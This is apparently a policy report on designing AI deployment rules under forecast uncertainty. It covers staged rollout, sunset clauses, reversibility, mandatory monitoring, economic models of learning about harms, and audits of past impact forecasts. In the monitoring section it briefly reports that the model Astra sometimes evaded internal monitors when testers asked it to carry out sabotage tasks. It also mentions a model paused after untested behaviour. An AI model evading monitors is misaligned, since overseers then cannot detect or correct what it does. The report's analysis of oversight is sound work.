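# Writing deployment rules for AI systems whose effects the deployer admits it cannot foresee

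## What a deployer concedes and what a rule can do about it

A deployment rule sets the conditions under which an organisation (the deployer) may put an AI system into use. The deployer may be the company that built the system or a hospital, bank or ministry that bought it. Many deployment rules depend on an impact forecast, which is a statement of how the system will affect people or institutions. The forecast is based on a pre-deployment assessment, in which someone tests the system before release or writes up its likely consequences. A regulator or manager then uses the forecast to decide whether to go ahead. If the deployer itself says that its forecasts are unreliable, the rule needs a different basis.

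Leading AI companies have now said roughly this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July after the company had paused an internal model that behaved in ways its tests had missed, says that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." OpenAI's undated statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, is more guarded. It says the company does not assume that it can predict all future challenges in alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) "solely from theoretical principles", which leaves room for predicting some of them from experience. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased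 AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report similar worries among staff at both companies.

Most of these statements concern how models behave. OpenAI's clearest admission about effects on the people and institutions around a model is older. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company described large productivity gains in tasks such as copywriting, which sometimes displaced jobs and sometimes created them, and said it lacked "a good understanding of the net effects".

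OpenAI treats its own uncertainty as a reason to deploy. It argues that test conditions never quite match real use, so some failures show up only in use, and that the safest course is therefore to release to a few people, watch closely, fix what breaks and widen access afterwards. A regulator can accept the premise and still object to the conclusion, because the company alone decides when it has learned enough from a release. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford raised this concern in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, after OpenAI held back another model in September 2026. He welcomed the decision but said that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

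### Three kinds of ignorance

"We cannot foresee the effects" can mean at least three things, and they call for different rules.

A deployer may be able to name the harm without knowing how likely it is. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties its safeguards to a model's capabilities, defines a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. One way a model can reach that level is by being able, without human help, to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them. In August, OpenAI knew it was worried about this but could not yet say whether its model Astra qualified. It did more testing, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on September 1 that the model met the threshold. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release with stronger safeguards. Capability tests can establish what Astra is able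 to do, but not how often someone will get past the safeguards and use it for an attack.

When a deployer can identify a specific harm but does not know whether its system could cause it, a rule can set out what to do in the meantime. A cautious rule treats a harm the deployer cannot rule out as one the system can cause. OpenAI partly took this approach in August, when it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Anthropic does something similar for chemical and biological weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, but it applies the protections meant for models that could.

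In other cases the deployer has only a loose estimate. The same system card raises Anthropic's rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing "increased uncertainty" after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that, with an unreleased model, the company was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. Outsiders may see more uncertainty than the deployer does. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development was "very low", and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support it.

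A deployer can justify a small release even when it knows the failure rate only roughly. Suppose a system fails badly somewhere between once in a million uses and once in ten thousand. Over a thousand uses, the expected number of bad failures is between 0.001 and 0.1. Over ten million uses, it is between 10 and 1,000. A regulator might reasonably allow a thousand uses and refuse ten million on the same evidence. So a rule should cap the number of uses at a level where the expected harm is tolerable even at the highest failure rate in the range, and raise the cap as the range narrows.

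The hardest harms to write rules for are those nobody has thought to list. OpenAI says, "We don't even have all the questions." When it opened its language model GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, it had prepared for political disinformation. It then caught hundreds of actors misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses and had underestimated how common others would be. Because it expected long misleading articles, it had also capped the length of the model's output, but a pilot study later found that such caps had little effect on violations of its policies.

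Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that his group's research shows that tests of single AI agents cannot always predict how a group of them will behave, and that group size alone can change the outcome. This is a reason to expect more surprises of this sort. A rule cannot set a threshold for a harm nobody has identified, but it can still specify how many people the system reaches, how long it runs before someone reconsiders the deployment, how quickly the deployer must be able to withdraw it, and who watches for problems in the meantime.

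### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still change its course, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

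The second half of the dilemma is that, in the meantime, people adjust to the technology, invest in it and acquire an interest in keeping it. A hospital that adopts software to read scans may stop training the staff who used to read them. If a fault is discovered five years later, the hospital has to choose between using flawed software and having no one to read the scans.

As Genus and Stirling complain, many writers cite the dilemma but leave out Collingridge's practical advice. He wanted decision-makers to keep several options open and to favour choices they could later correct. He called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its "control cost", and where that was unknown he preferred options with low fixed costs. He also valued technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that people can quickly discover and remedy a mistake, and that the mistake leaves them little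 worse off than the correct choice would have. None of this requires an accurate forecast of the harm, so it is a natural starting point for a rule that must be written without one.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the dilemma is real but less disabling than its starkest versions suggest. A new technology may cause harm in familiar ways. A novel factory process still burns fuel and emits substances whose chemistry is familiar, so regulators can predict much of the damage without fully understanding the process. In nuclear power and civil aviation, control is easier because a fairly small number of competent operators can build precaution into equipment and routine. Control has been harder where the causal mechanism is new, where the harm depends on how people and institutions respond, or where the technology is a diffuse and loosely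 defined set of capabilities.

General-purpose AI plausibly has all of those features, so the good record on air pollution may not carry over. But not every AI risk belongs in the hard group. Security engineers have studied network break-ins for decades, so they understand how a model that breaks into networks does harm better than anyone understands the harm from a model that changes how a profession trains its juniors. Regulation has often lagged behind a technology and then caught up, but the article cautions that this counts as success only if the damage done in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. That caution applies to both kinds of risk.

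A deployer that cannot foresee a system's effects may also not know whose harm to consider or whom to consult. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge never explained how to identify the affected parties in advance. Jasanoff, a scholar of science and public policy, includes who will be affected among the questions that technical experts cannot settle with "conventional tools of prediction".

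### Four instruments

Early in deployment, when a system's effects are still unknown, staged rollout limits how many people are exposed while the deployer learns about them, and mandatory monitoring helps the deployer learn sooner. Later, when the system is harder to control, reversibility requirements keep it practical to change or withdraw, and sunset clauses force a new decision about whether to continue.

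A sunset clause ends whatever it applies to on a fixed date unless someone renews it. If the forecast was wrong, the clause does nothing until that date, when someone has to decide again using whatever has been learned since. A clause that sets only a date doesn't specify what the renewing body must examine, so it allows renewal without any evidence.

A sunset clause can end either the authorisation to deploy a system or the regulation that restricts it. Under the first, an expiring permission, the system stops if nobody acts. Under the second, an expiring rule, the restriction lapses. Suppose a law lets benefits offices screen claims with an AI system, provided that an official checks every refusal, and carries an end date of December 31, 2029. Politicians could call this a three-year sunset whether the date applies to the authorisation or to the duty to check, but the difference matters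 a great deal if the legislature is too busy to act. If the authorisation expires, the offices must switch the system off on January 1, which hurts them and anyone who has come to rely on it. If only the duty to check expires, the system keeps running with nobody obliged to check its refusals, which hurts claimants.

In a staged rollout, the deployer releases the system to a limited group first and makes each expansion conditional on the results of the previous stage, so fewer people are harmed if the forecast was wrong. This works best with a stop condition, a measurable event, fixed in advance, that triggers a pause or withdrawal. Releasing to some customers before others is not enough, because a staged rollout also needs a test that the early stage can fail. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its newest model to customers whom the US government had cleared, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported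 in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. Clearance of that kind controls who gets access but does not provide such a test. How large and how long a stage must be is still an open question. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing among the first 1,000, and a three-month stage of any size will miss a harm that takes years to develop.

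A reversibility requirement obliges a deployer to be able to withdraw a system and restore what it replaced within a stated time. The deployer can then go back if its forecast was wrong, so the system stays easy to control in Collingridge's sense. Switching the software off is usually easier than restoring what it replaced. The hospital in the earlier example would also need people who can still read scans, which means paying to keep a skill it hardly uses. The requirement does not settle who pays for that, or what to do about effects that withdrawal cannot undo, such as the loss of a home after a benefit was wrongly refused.

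Mandatory monitoring is a legal duty to collect and report evidence of a system's effects after release. If the forecast was wrong, monitoring is how anyone finds out in time to act. Legal force matters because a company can drop a voluntary programme, such as the strengthened monitoring in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recalls that Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of models it could not control, then rolled that back in February 2026. A legal duty still leaves open what to look for. OpenAI first built its detection systems around the misuse it expected, and had to rework them as other kinds turned up. The system may also evade monitoring, as OpenAI found Astra could sometimes do with its internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain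 sabotage tasks. Finally, a report changes nothing unless someone has the authority and the obligation to respond to it.

Lawmakers can combine these instruments in adaptive regulation, which is designed from the start to collect evidence and be revised. Whether the combination works depends on the questions left open above, and several kinds of evidence bear on them. Economic models can show when it is better to wait or go slowly, given assumptions about how fast people learn and how much damage they can undo. Audits of past impact forecasts can show how often official predictions were wrong, and in which direction. Case reports of AI systems that surprised their makers prove that a type of failure happens but are little help in estimating how often. Trials and permit schemes indicate what a stage of a given size can detect. The records of drugs and medical devices after approval show how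 long harms take to surface and how many go unreported, while past reversals show what it takes to go back. The best evidence on sunset clauses is what legislatures and agencies did when the expiry date arrived.

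## Economic models of deploying a technology while learning its harms

Since the 1970s, economists have studied how fast to proceed with something that may do harm when people will know more about it later. To use their models, economists need a probability that the technology is harmful, a guess at how much damage it would do, and an assumption about how people would learn whether it is harmful, but they don't need an accurate forecast. Recent models of AI lead to opposite recommendations mainly because they differ on that last assumption.

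### Option value

The basic idea comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974). If people cannot undo an act and would learn more about its consequences by waiting, then acting now gives up the value of that information. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

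Suppose, for example, that an AI system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 20% chance that it is harmful and also does damage of 4 per period. A planner, the economists' name for someone who counts everybody's gains and losses, decides whether to release it and values the second period at 0.9 of the first. On average the system brings 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 per period, so releasing it permanently is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38.

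Now suppose the planner will learn whether the system is harmful before the second period, whether or not it has been released. A planner who waits loses the first period's 0.2, but can then release the system only if it is harmless, which has a probability of 80%. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the planner should wait, even though the system is beneficial on average.

A planner who overlooked the coming information would value waiting at 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and would release. The option value, which many environmental economists call "quasi-option value", is 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives its general form as the expected value of the best choice made after learning, minus the value of the best choice made before. It is never negative, because a planner who learns something can still make the choice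 they would have made in ignorance. It also does not depend on a dislike of risk. Henry proved that even planners who are indifferent to risk will take irreversible decisions too often if they replace uncertain outcomes with their averages.

Immediate release is sometimes the better choice. If the chance of harm in the example were 5%, releasing immediately would be worth 1.52 and waiting about 0.86. An OECD chapter on quasi-option value adds that waiting has this value only if there is an opportunity to learn. In the example, the planner learned the truth at no cost and without anyone having to use the system.

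### Learning from use

That last assumption may be wrong for AI. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models the case where harm is discovered only through use. A planner chooses what share x of full deployment to allow in the first period. Each unit of deployment brings a benefit b and, if the system is harmful, a larger damage d. The planner initially believes the system is harmful with probability µ and discounts the second period by a factor δ.

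If the system is harmful, the planner detects the harm after the first period with probability x, the share of users who received the system. Releasing a harmful system to a tenth of users gives a 10% chance of detecting the harm, and releasing it to everyone makes detection certain. Detecting no harm makes the planner somewhat more confident that the system is safe, but a small release provides little reassurance. If the planner detects no harm after releasing the system to 1% of users, a 20% probability that it is harmful falls only to 19.8%.

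The earlier example used b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. If there were nothing to learn, the planner would release whenever b exceeds µd, which here means whenever µ is below 0.25.

Suppose first that the planner can fully withdraw the system. A full release is worth b − µd in the first period. In the second period the planner keeps the system if it is harmless and withdraws it otherwise, which adds δ(1 − µ)b. The total is positive as long as

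µ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb) = 1.9 / 4.9 ≈ 0.39.

So a planner may want to release the system even when they expect a loss in the first period. At µ = 0.3, the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second. A partial release is never best here, because detection rises in proportion to use and nothing done in the first period limits the planner's choices in the second.

If release is irreversible, whoever has the system in the first period keeps it. The planner can still decide whether to extend it to everyone else, so early use still teaches something worth knowing. When the planner extends the system after a quiet first period, the expected payoff is

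(x + δ)(b − µd) + δµ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The first term is the value of releasing to a share x of users now and to the rest later if the planner learns nothing. The second is the value of the information. With probability µx, the system is harmful and the planner finds out, which spares the remaining 1 − x of users a net loss of d − b. The second term is zero at x = 0, because the planner learns nothing, and at x = 1, because there are no users left to protect.

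The payoff is highest at

x = ½ + (b − µd) / (2δµ(d − b)).

At µ = 0.2 this is 0.5 + 0.2/1.08, or about 69%. A first stage of that size has an expected payoff of 0.43, compared with 0.38 for releasing to everyone at once. The formula reaches 100% when µ falls to b / (d + δ(d − b)), about 0.15, so below that the planner should release to everyone. Above about 0.29, even the best partial release has a negative expected payoff, so the planner should release to nobody.

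| Probability of harm (µ) | Best first stage, nothing to learn | Best first stage, reversible release | Best first stage, irreversible release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures follow from the payoffs and differ from the results of some formulas in the January 2024 manuscript. The manuscript's formula for the reversible cutoff has a minus sign where it needs a plus, which would put the cutoff at 0.61, where a full release has an expected loss of about 1.1. Its formula for the irreversible first stage would give 94% at µ = 0.2. The errors don't affect the general argument, and the abstract of the published version, Gans (2025), draws the same broad conclusions.

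The results in the table strongly support making deployment reversible. At a 30% probability of harm, the best first stage is to release the system to everybody if it can be withdrawn and to nobody if it can't. The results give weaker support for small first stages, since in the irreversible column the planner releases either to nobody or to roughly 40% of users or more. In *The right way to regulate AI* (Project Syndicate, 2024), Gans recommends both more small-scale experiments and reforms that make AI adoption easier to reverse. His model supports the second recommendation, but the first needs a different assumption about how quickly a small number of users reveals a harm.

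### Learning with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about harm as time passes. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, it causes damage in every sector that uses it, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. If a disaster is coming, it is equally likely to arrive in any year, however many sectors have switched. Each year without a disaster therefore makes the new technology seem safer, and would do so by the same amount even if nobody had adopted it.

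Under this assumption, early adoption exposes people to harm without teaching them anything extra. The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows. In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of disaster at 20%, with an average arrival time of 20 years if one happens. They assume a 50% chance that a sector using the technology cannot switch back, and damage of between one and five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of one falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

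If the technology grows 1.8 points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. In the model, a better technology spreads more slowly for two reasons. It does more damage when it goes wrong, and when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little of them. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

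These dates should not be read as forecasts, because they depend heavily on how soon a disaster would become apparent. If the average delay were two years instead of 20, the same formula would give full adoption after about 12 years in the slower-growth case.

The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about how people learn, as adding a laboratory to Gans's model, which he does, shows. Suppose that testing detects a harmful system with probability p even if nobody uses it, and that release is again irreversible with µ = 0.2. Releasing to everyone in the first period brings an expected gain of 0.2. But if the laboratory then finds harm, those users are stuck with a net loss of 3, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2 × p × 3, or 0.54p. A smaller release reduces the gain and the loss in the same proportion. Once p exceeds 37%, the expected loss is larger than the gain and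 the best first stage includes nobody, compared with 69% of users when the planner could learn only from use.

The best choice for a reversible release at µ = 0.3 also depends on how the harm can be discovered, even when the benefit, damage and probability of harm stay the same. The planner should release to everyone if only use can reveal the harm, but should wait for the results before releasing to anyone if a laboratory can reveal it.

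Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mainly for simplicity, that learning about a technology's harms does not depend on how widely it is adopted, though they also argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They leave for future work the possibility that early adoption helps people learn about harms.

Environmental economists had argued about the same point decades earlier. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish "independent learning", which does not require development, from "dependent learning", which does. An oil company can find out whether there is oil off the California coast only by drilling exploratory wells, whereas biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone building on the land. Fisher and Hanemann thought most uncertainty about environmental damage was of the second sort, but treated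 this as an empirical question to settle case by case.

A single AI system may have some harms that tests can reveal before release and others that emerge only through use. OpenAI's tests established before release that Astra could find and exploit flaws in well-defended systems. But no laboratory test can show how a hospital's training of junior staff will change over five years once software reads the scans. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the plain-language summary of Gans's argument, says that the case for a pause depends on learning about the harms during it. A rule that imposes a pause should therefore specify which tests will be done during the pause and who will run them.

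Whether people learn about harms as time passes or only from use also matters for sunset clauses. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox" in which low-damage sectors may adopt the technology freely while high-damage sectors must wait until a set date. In their model, this restriction can safely expire on a well-chosen date because time alone has made a disaster less likely. If people learn only from use, the date may arrive without anyone knowing more about how the system behaves in the sectors that had to wait.

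### A developer more optimistic than its regulator

A planner's best policy is of limited use if the company that has the system prefers a different one. Acemoglu and Lensman find that private firms adopt a technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage it causes. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) add that a developer may also sincerely consider its system safer than the rest of society does.

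In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a developer first sells its system to some number of users, may learn about its risks, and then either sells it to everyone or withdraws it. Each person's use can harm everybody else. The developer bears at most a single household's share of that harm, and it also expects less harm than society does. When the risks are high enough to concern it, the developer tests the system before a full release, but on too many people. Afterwards it may keep selling a system that it should withdraw. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as a real case of a developer limiting a release to learn.

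The textbook remedy is to tax the developer an amount equal to the harm it causes. This would lead the developer to make the right decisions if it agreed with society about the risks, but an optimistic developer expects a small bill. If society expects $10 million of damage and the developer expects $1 million, the tax deters the developer only as much as a $1 million charge would. A developer that is certain its system is harmless will ignore the tax. Limited liability weakens the tax further, because a company that cannot pay for a catastrophe has less reason to avoid causing one.

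The regulator could instead tax the developer in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. This works for the final decision, because the regulator can set the tax at zero if it wants the system released and at the full sale price if it wants the system withdrawn. It works less well for the test, because the number of people a developer wants to include depends partly on what it expects to learn. The right tax therefore depends on the developer's private beliefs. If the regulator asks about these, the developer has a reason to exaggerate its worries, because that would lower its tax. A single rate for all developers will be too low for some and too high for others.

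Guerreiro and colleagues therefore have the regulator control the number of users directly, in two stages:

- If the expected benefits exceed the expected harm to everyone, the regulator allows a full release at once. If they do not, it caps the number of users at the level that best balances what the test would teach against the harm it might do.
- After the test, the regulator either allows a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

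The regulator can set the cap without knowing what the developer believes, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and so will want to sell at least as many licences as the cap allows. A developer more worried than its regulator might test on too few people, and a cap could not make it include more.

At the second stage, the regulator counts both the harm found in the test and the remaining uncertainty against the system. A system that showed little harm in the test can therefore still fail if much uncertainty remains. In a real rule, an inconclusive first stage would not entitle the deployer to expand deployment.

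The model also covers harm that users do to themselves without noticing, such as losing a skill by relying on the system too much. People who overlook the harm will pay as much as they would for a harmless product. The developer then has even less reason to hold back deployment, and the regulator can learn little from strong sales about whether the product is good for its buyers.

Other work is more favorable to liability. In a separate paper on regulating innovation, Gans finds that liability and other measures applied after the fact do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charging developers for actual damage works well when developers know far more than regulators, the two largely agree about the risks, and courts can enforce payment. The first condition is less plausible when a deployer says it cannot foresee its system's effects.

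### When a small test is enough

Whether a first stage can be small depends on how quickly information accumulates as users are added. Guerreiro and colleagues set the probability that a test with n users produces information at

(n/κ)^α, for n up to κ.

Here κ is the smallest number of users that guarantees a result. (The original notation for the number of users is µ₁; this report uses n to avoid confusion with the probability of harm.) The exponent α, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how much a small test reveals compared with a large one. If a million users would guarantee a result, a test on 10,000 has a 10% chance of producing information when α is 0.5 and a 63% chance when α is 0.1.

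If the chance of detecting harm follows this curve, with κ equal to the whole population, the best first stage in Gans's irreversible example at µ = 0.2 falls from 69% to 51% when α is 0.5, and to about 15% when α is 0.1. It can be smaller still if a fraction of the population is enough to produce a result. Fisher and Hanemann had argued more generally in 1985 that, even where people can learn only by going ahead, the right amount to do first depends on how quickly the returns to further development diminish.

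These values of α are illustrative, and the right value depends on the harm. If a benefits system misreads a form that almost every claimant submits, a few dozen claims will expose the fault, so α is close to zero. But if a rare harm affects one user in 10,000 at random, going from 100 users to 1,000 raises the chance of detection nearly tenfold, which is close to Gans's assumption and weakens the case for small tests.

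Baronchelli found that group size alone can change how AI agents behave, which suggests that some failures will not appear until a system is in wide use. For these failures, the first 1% of users would reveal less than 1% of what a full release would. No value of α between 0 and 1 can represent this, because the formula always makes the first users the most informative. A regulator who relied on the formula would make the first stage too small to find the problem, and would then be wrongly reassured by the result.

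### Harms nobody is looking for

All three models assume that someone will recognise the harm. In Gans's model, a signal of harm is never a false alarm, and a full release removes all doubt. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, everyone knows when the disaster has happened. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a large enough test always produces information about the harm. OpenAI could not rely on this with GPT-3, which people misused in ways the company had not anticipated.

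Gans's example can show how much more cautious the planner should be when monitoring is poor. Suppose that µ covers every kind of harm, but the people monitoring the system would recognise only half of the harms it might do. With a reversible release, the highest probability of harm at which the planner should go ahead falls from 0.39 to 0.30. If the monitors would recognise none, it falls to 0.25, the same as when there is nothing to learn.

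When a release is irreversible, weaker monitoring has the perverse effect of making the best first stage larger. At µ = 0.2, the best first stage rises from 69% to 87% of users if the monitors would recognise only half of the harms, and to 100% if they would recognise fewer than about 37%. In the model, the planner holds some users back only to protect them if the first stage goes badly, so there is less reason to do so when the first stage is unlikely to reveal anything.

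Option value is therefore a poor argument for caution about harms that nobody would notice. Caution about those harms needs another basis, such as a higher estimate of µ to allow for harms missing from the list, or a limit on exposure that stays in place even when monitoring finds nothing. It also helps to have alternatives if an unexpected harm is discovered. Gans suggests public support for a wider range of AI designs, so that regulators can switch to a safer one. This is close to Collingridge's advice to keep several options open.

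The models also need values for the probability of damage, µ, and its size, d, which a deployer with unreliable forecasts cannot supply. If the damage in Gans's example is 10 instead of 4, the cutoff falls from 0.25 to 0.10 when there is nothing to learn, from 0.39 to 0.17 for a reversible release, and from 0.15 to 0.06 for a full irreversible release. A deployer who knows only that the damage is between 4 and 10, and its probability between 5% and 30%, could use the model to justify releasing to everyone or to nobody. The models are therefore more useful for comparing kinds of rule than for setting the numbers in one. They also treat a 1% chance of losing 100 as no worse than a certain loss of 1, which few people would accept if losing 100 meant a catastrophe.

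These models also treat withdrawal simply. When release is reversible, Gans's planner can withdraw the system immediately and at no cost. If withdrawal cost as much as one period's benefit, a full release would be better than none only up to µ = 0.33. Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector a fixed chance of being unable to switch back, however long it has used the technology. Guerreiro and colleagues represent an irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, so a test has no value and the regulator either approves or forbids the system. None of these models captures Collingridge's worry that a technology becomes harder to control as people adjust to it. How hard withdrawal is in practice has to be judged from past reversals.

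In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the harm in the first period equals the long-run harm plus an error that averages zero, so early results are not biased in either direction. That is unlikely for slow harms such as the gradual loss of a professional skill, where the early harm will almost always be smaller than the eventual harm. A regulator who treated low early harm as an unbiased estimate of the long-run harm would then approve too many systems.

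## Audits that compared official impact forecasts with outcomes

The economic models need a probability of harm and an estimate of its size. Officials have long written such forecasts, mostly about dams, roads and power stations. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required US federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before a major project goes ahead. In the first decade, 75 agencies wrote 10,475 statements, and governments elsewhere copied the procedure. A few researchers later compared the forecasts with what happened.

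### Environmental impact statements

Paul Culhane, working with Friesema and Beecher, ran one of the most detailed audits and described it in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). His team counted 1,105 forecasts in 29 US impact statements from the 1970s, then looked for evidence on 239 impacts in existing records and 120 interviews. They found adequate numerical data for only 53% of these impacts and judged the rest from interviews, documents and simple facts, such as whether an agency had carried out a promised measure.

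The team rated 65 of the 239 impacts (27%) as close to the forecast. Another 64 matched mainly because the forecasts were vague. In St. Paul, Minnesota, for example, the housing department wrote that local schools had "sufficient capacity" for children from a new apartment complex. Enrolment at the nearest school had fallen from almost 600 to about 300, so the forecast would have been correct whether the complex doubled enrolment or reduced it.

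Only 15 outcomes clearly contradicted the forecast. One involved a housing development near a firing range in Virginia. The same department had written that "there is no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range", but in 1983 poor shooting by military police sent a few dozen stray bullets into several houses and yards.

When the forecast had the right direction but the wrong size, the impact was smaller than forecast in 25 cases and larger in 10. In another 18 cases, the agency had forecast an effect and the auditors detected none. Of these 43 overestimates, 20 were economic forecasts, which often described a project's benefits, so caution by the agencies may not explain all of them. The Army Corps of Engineers also overestimated a benefit when it deepened a channel near Boston so that larger tankers could use it. Fewer large ships came afterwards because the power station that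 had been their main customer closed, and the auditors counted this forecast among the 15 contradictions.

Forecasts on controversial subjects had the lowest average accuracy, which suggests that forecasts may be a poor way to settle disputes about deployment.

A later British audit found forecasts to be more accurate. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions from 28 projects. They could check 488 (56%), and judged 79% of those to be accurate or nearly accurate. The headline figures do not separate overestimates from underestimates.

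R.C. Buckley's 1991 Australian study covered 181 impact statements and found the predictions less than 50% accurate, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*. That looks worse than the British 79%, but comparing the two is risky because Buckley's figure could describe how close the typical prediction came rather than how many came true. The figure also doesn't show how many predictions Buckley could test or which way they erred. EIANZ's *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, an undated article from a professional body in Australia and New Zealand, describes over-prediction and under-prediction as common and impacts that nobody identified as rare.

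The American and British audits support that last point. Culhane's interviews found three impacts that nobody had anticipated and five that agencies had badly understated, and Wood and colleagues found six unpredicted impacts. These numbers are only partly reassuring, because an auditor who relies on existing records and local informants will miss any harm that nobody has noticed. The one harmful surprise in the American audit, toxic material stirred up by dredging in Tacoma Harbour, was discovered only because later studies showed that the sediment was toxic.

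### What regulations cost and what they achieved

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the forecast costs of 28 regulations, mostly American rules on pollution and workplace safety, with later estimates of the actual costs. Officials had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three.

The total cost of a pollution rule is the cost of removing each tonne multiplied by the number of tonnes removed. For federal environmental and workplace rules, officials' forecasts of the cost per unit were often about right, and were too high about as often as they were too low. Officials made more of their errors in forecasting quantity. A rule that removes less pollution than forecast costs less but also does less good, so a lower total cost than forecast doesn't necessarily mean the rule was a better bargain than officials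 expected.

Suppose officials expect a rule to remove 1,000 tonnes of a pollutant at $100 a tonne, with each tonne removed worth $150 to the public. They forecast a cost of $100,000 and a benefit of $150,000. If firms remove only 600 tonnes, the cost falls to $60,000 and the benefit to $90,000. If firms instead remove all 1,000 tonnes at $60 a tonne, the cost is again $60,000, but the benefit is still $150,000. Auditors who checked only costs could not distinguish these two cases.

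Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), a working paper on 25 rules, includes cases where costs or benefits differed from official forecasts. Spending on a 1976 rule for coke ovens was far below the forecast, mainly because many firms did not fully comply. Officials slightly underestimated the cost of repairs required by vehicle inspections and greatly overestimated how much those repairs would reduce emissions. By contrast, the phase-out of ozone-depleting refrigerants was cheaper than expected partly because car makers switched to a substitute that nobody could produce commercially when officials made their first forecast.

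Forecasters have particular trouble predicting how people will respond to a rule. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers studies of 13 major rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency. For nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in a substantially different way than the agency had assumed. Responses are probably harder to predict for an office that has just acquired an AI system than for power stations and factories, which regulators have studied for decades.

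The direction of error also seems to depend on who makes the forecast and who can complain about it. Harrington and colleagues note that regulated firms will object if an agency underestimates their costs, but have much less reason to correct an overestimate. Forecasts for public works err in the opposite direction, because the people making them often want the project. One study found that local officials in eight American cities had grossly overestimated ridership on new rail lines and underestimated their costs. A company forecasting the effects of its own AI system is more like those officials than like an environmental regulator.

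### Wrong forecasts and uncheckable ones

Of the 865 British predictions, Wood and colleagues confirmed 44% as accurate or nearly so and found 12% inaccurate. They could not check the other 44%, mainly because data were missing, the prediction was vague, or its timing made it impossible to test. The true accuracy rate could therefore be anywhere from 44% to 88%.

Although both are failures, a wrong forecast is more useful than one that can't be checked, because people can compare it with what happened, work out which assumption failed and do better next time. An uncheckable forecast can remain in use for decades without anyone learning whether it was accurate.

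Much of the difficulty in checking forecasts comes from how they are written. Fewer than a quarter of the 1,105 forecasts in Culhane's sample contained a number, and only one gave a numerical probability that the impact would occur. To check a forecast, an auditor needs to know at least what to measure, where or in whom, by when, and what result would count as a miss. Most of these forecasts omitted at least one of these details.

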